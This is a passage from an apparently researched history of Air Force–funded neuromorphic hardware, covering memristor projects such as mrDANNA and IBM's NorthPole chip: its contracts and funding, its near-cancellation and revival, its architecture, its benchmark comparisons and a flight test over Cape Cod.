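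The Massachusetts team also developed a "diffusive" memristor, which contains silver and returns to high resistance by itself after a pulse. It can act as a spiking neuron. Several small pulses make it conduct, but only if they arrive close enough together. The number of pulses needed varies from one firing to the next. The team connected eight of these neurons to an 8-by-8 grid of ordinary memristors and got a distinct response to each of the letters U, M, A and S, drawn on 4 by 4 pixels. A follow-up network with 24 synapses learned to group the letters without labels, with software handling some of the steps between layers.

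### mrDANNA

The next project aimed at a chip that a factory could make. In January 2016, the SUNY Polytechnic Institute (SUNY Poly) in New York announced that it and the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, had been awarded a $2.4 million AFRL grant, with $1.2 million going to SUNY Poly (SUNY Poly, 2016). Tennessee would design a "memristive dynamic adaptive neural network array", or mrDANNA, and SUNY Poly would make it in its Albany chip plant.

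Tennessee already had a digital version running on programmable chips, with up to about 5,000 elements, each of which could serve as a neuron or a synapse. The designers expected to fit ten times as many elements into the same area by using memristors. Their software would design networks by a form of artificial evolution, starting with random networks and repeatedly altering and combining the best ones.

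SUNY Poly built its memristors between the first two layers of metal wiring, as part of a 65-nanometre manufacturing process, whereas Massachusetts had added its memristors on top of finished chips. The SUNY Poly chips included grids of 512 by 512 memristors, several designs of neuron and an all-digital array. *Development of a Memristive Dynamic Adaptive Neural Network Array (mrDANNA)*, the Air Force Research Laboratory's 2019 final report, gives a memristor yield of nearly 100%, though the highest resistance a device could reach varied across each wafer.

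The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Multifunctional Nanotechnology Research* (2016) reported endurance of more than 450,000 switching cycles. By 2019 the researchers had run a device for 10 billion cycles, although its behaviour became more variable after 1.5 billion. This endurance is ample for a network whose weights rarely change. A synapse that switched fully every millisecond would reach 1.5 billion cycles in about 17 days, but learning would normally involve smaller and less frequent changes.

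Variation was a more serious problem. Over the first 100 million cycles, the low-resistance state stayed close to 4,900 ohms, with a standard deviation of 185 ohms, but the high-resistance state ranged from 6,300 ohms to 4 million ohms. Short pulses could raise the resistance in small steps, but it fell abruptly.

*Full CMOS-Memristor Implementation of a Dynamic Neuromorphic Architecture*, by Cady, Beckmann and colleagues, describes a synapse made from two memristors, one for positive and one for negative weights. The synapse can change gradually in both directions, because raising one memristor's resistance strengthens it and raising the other's weakens it. To reduce the variation, SUNY Poly applied a pulse, read the resistance and repeated until it reached the target. The results for four levels were as follows.

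| Target (ohms) | Average achieved (ohms) | Standard deviation (ohms) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,750 | 2,790 | 41 |
| 5,000 | 5,610 | 425 |
| 7,750 | 8,380 | 479 |
| 10,500 | 11,300 | 617 |

The levels overlap very little, so the method worked, though the repeated reads take extra time. But four levels give only two bits per memristor, compared with the six bits that Massachusetts reported and AFRL assumed in its slides. A pair of memristors gives seven possible weights.

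The researchers simulated the effect of this variation on two pole-balancing networks, both chosen because they could work with seven weight levels. As the simulated variation rose to the level of the real devices, the network with perfectly regular neurons got worse, while the one with deliberately noisy neurons kept its top median score. This suggests that a network designed to cope with noise can also cope with imprecise memristors, though two hand-picked networks are a small sample.

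SUNY Poly tested one small neuromorphic circuit on the finished chips, which combined conventional logic with a memristor output layer. The logic matched software exactly, and programming three memristors produced three distinct output levels. The team had not yet trained the circuit to classify anything. The digital array still needed more layers of wiring before full testing, and Tennessee had yet to evaluate the neuron circuits. The project therefore ended with detailed measurements of memristors but none of a complete mrDANNA network running.

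### Towards a complete processor

In April 2019, SUNY Poly (2019) announced a further $1,768,000 in AFRL funding over three years. Nathaniel Cady, who led the SUNY Poly side of mrDANNA, would choose that project's best neuron and synapse designs and build a fully functional memristor processor for tasks such as navigation and obstacle avoidance. Cady named reliability and power consumption as the main challenges. The announcement said the work could lead to computing up to 1,000 times as powerful as what was then available, a hope that was not based on a test.

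Manufacturing was also an obstacle. In slides from 2021, Hayduk estimated that military platforms might need around 10,000 memristor chips, far too few to interest commercial chipmakers. Hayduk proposed a programme called NeuroPipe, in which military laboratories would develop new devices and have them made at a US plant.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Fully Integrated Memristor System for Neuromorphic and Analog Computing* (2022) reports the next major results, from a project in Massachusetts that ran from August 2018 to December 2021. The team joined two 128-by-64 grids through 64 hardware neurons, which replaced the software neurons of the earlier work. Software still helped with training, but the trained network ran entirely in hardware and recognized 93.63% of handwritten digits, again shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. The higher score doesn't show that hardware neurons are more accurate,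 because the network also had more hidden neurons and a different training method. The neurons were off-the-shelf amplifiers on four circuit boards. The researchers estimated that putting them on a chip would make them about 33 times as power-efficient as a digital equivalent.

They also stacked eight layers of memristors to process many parts of an image at once. The stack ran the first stage of a digit-recognition network, and software ran the rest. Accuracy was 98.10%, compared with 98.11% for software alone. The stack's weights were only −1, 0 or +1, so this result did not depend on setting the memristors to many fine levels.

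Two other experiments addressed drawbacks of the earlier grids. One replaced the transistor at each crossing with a "selector", a smaller device that blocks current at low voltage and can be stacked with the memristor. A selector survived 100 million cycles, but the largest grid the team built with selectors was 2 by 2, and its results for larger grids came from simulations.

The other experiment tried to reduce power by using memristors with higher resistance. Their current is no longer proportional to voltage, which normally makes the multiplication inaccurate. The team therefore kept the voltage fixed, represented each input by the length of a pulse, and measured the total charge from each column. In simulation, with pulses of 0.1 volts, this saved energy only when the resistance was about 20 times higher than before, partly because the pulses lasted 64 times as long. The researchers built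 the circuit boards to run a 128-by-64 grid this way, but had not yet measured the power saving on them.

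## Contracts and flight tests after Blue Raven

IBM's Dharmendra Modha first had the idea for NorthPole, TrueNorth's successor, on 30 May 2015, months before AFRL expected its first small TrueNorth boards. *NorthPole* (Modha, 2023) states that the main aim was to cut TrueNorth's capital cost, meaning the cost of making enough chips for a given job. IBM's management supported the project from 2015, and AFRL's first NorthPole contract followed in September 2018, two months after the laboratory unveiled Blue Raven. NorthPole therefore did not originate from the Blue Raven results. AFRL's earlier TrueNorth work may have helped, and Modha thanked both Qing Wu and Mark Barnell when IBM published the chip.

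### The contracts

AFRL signed three NorthPole contracts with IBM, each after a competition that drew two bids.

| Signed | Work | Maximum value | Planned end |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | Plan and develop a "neural inference machine" | $14.8 million | June 2019 |
| August 2019 | Design, make and test a prototype chip | About $60 million, later $74,999,951 | November 2021, later February 2023 |
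| May 2024 | Build and test the "NorthPole Hub" | $48,193,724 | May or July 2027 |

Reports of the 2018 award differ on what IBM had to produce. Forrester (2018) wrote that IBM would build and deliver a new system, but Nelson (2019) described the contract as help with hardware and software specifications. Nelson's version is more plausible, because nine months is very little time to design and manufacture a new chip. The 2019 contract paid for the prototype itself. Defense Daily's *Contract Award* puts its original ceiling at $59,999,958 and reports that AFRL later added $14,999,993 from fiscal 2021 funds.

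The three ceilings total about $138 million, but a ceiling is only the most that the government may pay. The amount it has formally committed, or "obligated", can be much less. AFRL obligated the full $14.8 million at once in 2018, ExecutiveBiz reported. On the 2024 contract, it obligated $500,000 at signing. That total had reached $9.3 million, or 19% of the ceiling, by 25 March 2025, according to HigherGov's *FA875024CB040*, a database record of the contract. In January 2026, about halfway through the contract's term, HigherGov listed no changes after that date. The Pentagon may have been funding the work slowly, or the database may have been out of date.

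The Defense Department's announcement gave 28 May 2027 as the completion date, while HigherGov lists 28 July 2027. The contract covers the hardware and software for a NorthPole platform on test boards, with work at IBM's Almaden laboratory in California and at AFRL in Rome. IBM recovers its costs but earns no fee.

Other offices can fund contracts that carry AFRL's name. HigherGov lists the Pentagon's research and engineering office as the funder of the 2024 award. That office had also helped keep NorthPole going.

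### Cancellation and revival

In DefenseScoop's *What IBM's new AI-enabling, brain-inspired computer chips could mean for DOD*, Maynard Holliday, then Assistant Secretary of Defense for Critical Technologies, described how the Pentagon revived IBM's NorthPole chip. When he returned to the Pentagon in 2021, he learned that the project had been "canceled by the previous administration". Its supporters told him that they were close to finishing and that the military needed the chip. The Office of the Secretary of Defense then paid IBM to complete it and have a US factory make a small number.

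Holliday did not explain when or how the project was cancelled. The 2019 contract still existed when AFRL added the fiscal 2021 money and extended the work to February 2023, so officials had probably cut off NorthPole's future funding without ending the contract. The extra $15 million may have been part of the rescue. Modha's account is vaguer but consistent with Holliday's. He said the project met technical, economic and political obstacles and "nearly died many times".

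A chip project is especially vulnerable just before manufacturing because sending the design to the factory is irreversible, and a mistake means losing "a year and the budget" (Modha, 2026, *False Positives and False Negatives*). The first manufactured version of NorthPole worked. GlobalFoundries made the chip in New York, and IBM held a workshop in August 2023 to teach early users how to program it.

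Holliday wanted government laboratories to test the prototype and report back to IBM, which would revise it once or twice before large-scale production. In 2023 he was encouraging IBM to seek money for that step under the CHIPS and Science Act, a US law that subsidizes chip manufacturing. The 2024 NorthPole Hub contract, which includes test boards and demonstrations, is still part of the prototype stage.

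### From spikes to ordinary arithmetic

NorthPole keeps TrueNorth's most important idea, putting memory beside the circuits that use it, but drops the spikes. A TrueNorth neuron receives a 1 or a 0 on each line, while NorthPole multiplies and adds numbers of 2, 4 or 8 bits. For example, with inputs of 12, 0 and 5 and weights of 3, −7 and 2, NorthPole calculates 36 + 0 + 10 = 46 directly. TrueNorth would have to spread the 12 and the 5 over several input lines or ticks.

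| | TrueNorth | NorthPole |
|---|---|---|
| Cores | 4,096 | 256 |
| Memory per core | 12.75 KB | 768 KB |
| Signals | One-bit spikes | Numbers, mostly of 2, 4 or 8 bits |
| Timing | Reacts to spikes within each tick | Follows a schedule fixed in advance |
| Manufacturing process | 28 nm | 12 nm |

Modha attributes the change to differences between brain tissue and silicon. The brain has a vast number of slow neurons, each wired permanently to its own synapses, whereas silicon works better with fewer, faster units that switch from one job to another. NorthPole therefore stores one copy of a network's weights across its cores and moves them to wherever the chip needs them next.

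*IBM NorthPole Neural Inference Machine* (Modha, Akopyan and colleagues, 2023) describes four separate sets of wiring that make this possible. One set delivers the instructions for each layer of a neural network to the cores before the layer runs. Another delivers the weights while the layer runs. The cores multiply the weights by the layer's inputs and use a third set to exchange partial sums with their neighbours. The fourth rearranges the results as inputs for the next layer.

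Software schedules all of this beforehand. The cores never wait for data from distant memory, and they run the same steps whatever the image contains. That makes the chip's speed predictable, but the chip largely lacks TrueNorth's ability to save energy when little is happening. A host computer needs only three commands: write the input, run the network, and read the result.

NorthPole has 22 billion transistors on 800 square millimetres of silicon. Its 224 megabytes of memory consist of 192 in the cores and 32 that hold inputs and outputs. Each core can perform 2,048 operations per clock cycle at 8-bit precision, and the clock runs at up to 425 megahertz, according to StatNano (2023). The chip's peak is therefore

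$$256 \times 2{,}048 \times 425 \text{ million} \approx 223 \text{ trillion operations per second}$$

Halving the precision to 4 bits doubles that rate, and dropping to 2 bits doubles it again. Users can set the precision of each layer separately, using higher precision where rounding reduces accuracy the most.

This flexibility removes much of the accuracy problem that TrueNorth had. Modha and colleagues reported that a speech-recognition network got almost the same share of words wrong at 8 bits (28.44%) as at 32 bits (28.69%). But like TrueNorth, NorthPole only does inference.

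### The comparison with Nvidia's V100

IBM's best-known result for NorthPole uses ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. *Neural inference at the frontier of energy, space, and time*, the October 2023 *Science* article that introduced the chip, compares it with a GPU made with a similar 12-nanometre process. NorthPole processed 25 times as many images per joule and five times as many per second per transistor, and it returned results in 1/22 of the time. StatNano identifies the GPU as Nvidia's V100.

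NorthPole and the V100 are similar physically. The Next Platform pointed out that the V100 has 21.1 billion transistors on 812 square millimetres, so NorthPole's advantage cannot come from a bigger chip or finer manufacturing. If IBM measured the energy and transistor ratios at the same settings, NorthPole processed about five times as many images per second on about a fifth of the power.

Nvidia had introduced the V100 in 2017, though, so it was an old chip to compare against in 2023. Modha wrote that NorthPole also beat newer chips, including one made with a 4-nanometre process, in images per joule and images per second per transistor. IBM took the other chips' figures in those wider comparisons from published sources, so differences in how each company ran the test could affect the ratios. But IBM counted the power of NorthPole's whole board, which is a stricter measure than the chip-only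 figures that made TrueNorth look better.

The Next Platform also reported IBM's statement that NorthPole was about 4,000 times faster than TrueNorth on ResNet-50 and on Yolo-v4, a network that finds objects in images. But NorthPole needs more power in absolute terms. In an IBM language-model test, NorthPole cards drew an average of 42 watts each, while each 16-chip TrueNorth board in Blue Raven stayed within 15 watts. A card would fit easily into the 400-to-500-watt budget of AFRL's drone pod, but it would be much harder to power for a soldier relying on batteries, one of the users DARPA had in mind for TrueNorth.

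### Running language models

IBM next tested NorthPole on large language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Modha (2024) announced that 16 NorthPole cards in one server had run a model with 3 billion parameters, or adjustable weights. The cards produced 28,356 tokens per second in total, with less than a millisecond between tokens for each user. NorthPole produced 72.7 times as many tokens per joule as a 4-nanometre GPU when both had to respond quickly.

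That ratio comes from conditions that suit NorthPole. GPUs are most efficient when they process many requests together, but this makes each user wait longer, so they can't do it when answers must be very fast. For work that can wait, such as summarizing documents overnight, the 72.7 ratio is a poor guide to the likely saving.

DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, expanded the design to 288 cards in one rack of 18 servers. Their main test used IBM's 8-billion-parameter Granite-3.3 model. One copy of the model needs 84 cards and serves 28 users at once, with 2.8 milliseconds between tokens. The rack has room for three copies. After two weeks of further training on eight Nvidia GPUs, the low-precision version averaged 56.8 on 19 benchmarks, compared with 56.4 for the original.

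The system needs so many cards because it keeps everything on the chip. At 4 bits each, 8 billion weights take up 4 gigabytes, which would fill the core memory of about 20 chips. The system also has to store a record of every user's conversation, and it does most of its other work at 8 bits. Doubling the maximum conversation length from 2,048 tokens to 4,096 halves the number of users to 14. By the same arithmetic, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 2,500 chips for its weights alone.

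DeBole and colleagues estimated the rack's power at 30 kilowatts by measuring 10 kilowatts for one copy of the model, which ran on six servers, and multiplying by three. One copy generated 10,341 tokens per second, so each token used roughly a joule. The 84 cards drew under 55 watts each, so they accounted for at most 4.6 of the 10 kilowatts. As with Blue Raven's boards, more than half of the power went to components other than the special chips, in this case mainly ordinary processors, memory and fans.

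This 730-kilogram machine is for businesses rather than aircraft, and IBM connected it to watsonx, its commercial AI service. DeBole and colleagues credited the Air Force's 2019 contract with supporting the chip research they built on.

### The flight over Cape Cod

NorthPole has also flown aboard an aircraft called the Airborne Radar Testbed. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works mainly for the Defense Department, installed the processor and flew the aircraft over Joint Base Cape Cod in Massachusetts. According to the laboratory's *NorthPole AI Processor Flight Testing*, NorthPole detected test vehicles on the ground as the aircraft's "multimodal" sensors collected images. The laboratory described the detections as accurate and said NorthPole used significantly less power than other commercial AI processors.

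It did not give the flight's date, but the same account appears in the laboratory's 2025 Impact Report as *Flight testing takes IBM's AI processor to new heights for technology readiness*, so the flight probably took place in 2025 or earlier. Modha (2026) drew attention to it in *MIT Lincoln Lab* that June.

The task closely resembles AFRL's two-sensor test on Blue Raven. The flight was more realistic in that the chip had to keep up with live sensors on a moving aircraft instead of working through stored images.

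However, the public account provides much weaker measurements than AFRL's. It gives no figures for accuracy, false alarms or power, and it does not name the processors that used more power or list the sensors. The phrase "test vehicles" suggests that the team knew what it was looking for, and perhaps where. The aircraft was not a small drone, as a photograph shows a researcher on board working at a keyboard. The flight is good evidence that NorthPole can work in the air with real sensors, but it does not show how well. The laboratory was still validating the technology with military users when it published the account.

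In 2026 an AI agent flew the X-62, an experimental fighter, through 27 intercepts of a live target over eight flights. The evidence connecting these flights with NorthPole is thin. Modha linked to news of them on his blog under "Brain-inspired Computing" and "Collaborations", the same headings he used for the Cape Cod test, which hints at some involvement. But Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) mentions neither IBM nor NorthPole, and Modha's post does not say that the chip was on board.

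### What NorthPole owes to TrueNorth

NorthPole could be seen as the Air Force's TrueNorth work developed into a usable chip. The same IBM team designed both chips, AFRL managed the contracts, and a military laboratory eventually flight-tested NorthPole on a task that AFRL had chosen years earlier. In *About Me*, Modha puts total funding for IBM's brain-inspired computing since 2008 at more than $225 million, mostly from the Defense Department, and counts over 100 NorthPole users.

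NorthPole is usable in the sense that researchers can program it and put it in an aircraft, but IBM described it as a research prototype in both 2023 and 2025, and the volume production that Holliday hoped for would have required further versions. Modha, who led the project, left IBM in July 2026 and founded a startup the next month.

A different interpretation is that NorthPole succeeded because IBM gave up on spikes. This explains much of its improvement over TrueNorth. One-bit signals had reduced TrueNorth's accuracy and required extra cores, with little benefit for the Eedn networks that AFRL ran on Blue Raven. Modha told the journal PNAS in 2025 that his team was "driven not so much by neuroscience" as by the mathematical potential of the architecture.

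NorthPole probably beat the V100 because of its low-precision arithmetic and its memory beside the processing units, both of which TrueNorth already had in some form. Dropping spikes cannot explain that result, because the V100 does not use spikes either. IBM kept TrueNorth's placement of memory, which reduces data movement, and replaced the spikes, which made ordinary neural networks awkward to run. It is hard to tell how much each change contributed, because IBM also moved from a 28-nanometre process to a 12-nanometre one and redesigned almost everything else.
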